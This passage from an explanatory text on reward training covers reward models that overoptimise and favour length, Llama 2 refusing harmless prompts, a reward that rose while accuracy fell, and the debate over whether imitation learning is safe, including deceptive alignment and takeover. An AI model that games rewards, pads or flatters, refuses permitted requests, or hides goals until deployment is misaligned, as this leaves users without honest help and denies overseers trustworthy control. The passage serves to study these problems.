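At first, both columns on the right rise because training removes the wrong answer, which annotators and readers both dislike. After that, training mostly shifts answers from A to B. The score keeps rising while the true quality falls below its starting point, and a 60% preference for padding produces a model that pads 97% of the time. A slight preference for answers that agree with the user would grow in the same way.

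Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in real summaries when they trained policies against an early reward model, using different values of β. With light optimisation, annotators liked the summaries better. With further optimisation, the annotators' ratings fell while the reward model's predicted ratings stayed high, and eventually the model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

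They also found that a reward model can favour longer summaries more strongly than its annotators do. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 83% of the time overall and 63% of the time when it was shorter. Edits that shorten a summary may improve it less, which would explain some of the drop for people, but the reward model's drop was more than twice as large.

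Two faults in the finished chatbots look similar, although nobody isolated their causes. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. *Llama 2* reports that adding more safety data made the model refuse more harmless requests. The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

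Automatic rewards avoid annotators' tastes but have errors of their own, as when D-REX found a loophole in a video game. In a 2026 account of training language models on small budgets, Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For rewards with several parts, Verma's remedy is to grant the parts other than correctness only when the answer is correct. The training algorithm can also make answers longer, independently of the reward. Verma notes that a flaw in the formula for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, inflated response length until a later version corrected it.

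### Is imitation safer?

Optimising for reward means searching for whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody has ever displayed. Some researchers see the lack of such a search as a reason to prefer imitation for very capable systems. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a sufficiently advanced model trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow extinction if they had, so a model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. They consider systems that plan over long periods to maximise a reward a serious threat, because those systems are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people.

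They reply to six objections. Two concern what an imitator might learn to copy.

The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a model might learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal by any means. Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour provides plenty of evidence against that rule. People who try hard to make a better computer chip don't first take over the world to ensure they succeed. Their answer is convincing if the training data is broad, because a model that expected people to pursue goals by any means would predict most of that data badly.

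The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to see itself as a character in a story about a superintelligent machine and acts out the plot. One reply is that a human author can describe such a machine but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of the author can't either. This argument holds for an exact copy of one author, but it is weaker for a model that combines the knowledge of many people or samples at a low temperature, since such a model can outperform each of its demonstrators.

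The other four objections involve something inside the model that pursues its own aims. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His first is that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions might seek more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would have evidence only of its choices affecting a computation, so the simplest description of its situation would not include any influence over the outside world. Yudkowsky's second objection is that a model that can simulate people's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that it needs only the limited planning that people do, and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out.

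Paul Christiano raised the possibility that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and plan to insert harmful "mistakes" at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that this hypothesis includes everything in the ordinary explanation of the data, plus the beings, so a predictor that favours simple explanations should give the ordinary one more weight.

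The last objection adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about *deceptive alignment*. A model might contain an agent with its own goals that imitates people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then acts differently once people use the model. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training such an agent only approves the output of the part that does the imitating. A component that approved every output would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive and becomes more complicated in networks that reuse the same weights for several purposes.

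Several of these replies depend on what a neural network finds simple, which nobody can yet measure well. The main argument also needs the imitation to be very good in a specific sense. Suppose that a model behaves in a way that no demonstrator ever would with probability ε. Its loss is then above the minimum by at least

−ln(1 − ε)

which is almost exactly ε when ε is small. A model whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum could therefore do something entirely unlike a person in up to 1% of cases. Most such errors would be clumsy, not dangerous, and a takeover would need a long series of competent ones. But a low average loss doesn't rule out rare behaviour, and a widely used model acts so often that rare behaviour will occur.

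Imitation also copies ordinary human failings. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a car that imitates human drivers may be much less safe than one trained to drive as people would prefer. Their point concerns common accidents, so it is compatible with the earlier claim about a catastrophe that no person has ever caused.

The safety case doesn't cover most current language models, because they go through reward training after they learn to imitate. It also doesn't automatically cover every model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. The argument rests on what people have never done, but many demonstrations now come from other models that developers trained with rewards. If the demonstrator pursues rewards, a faithful copy will too.
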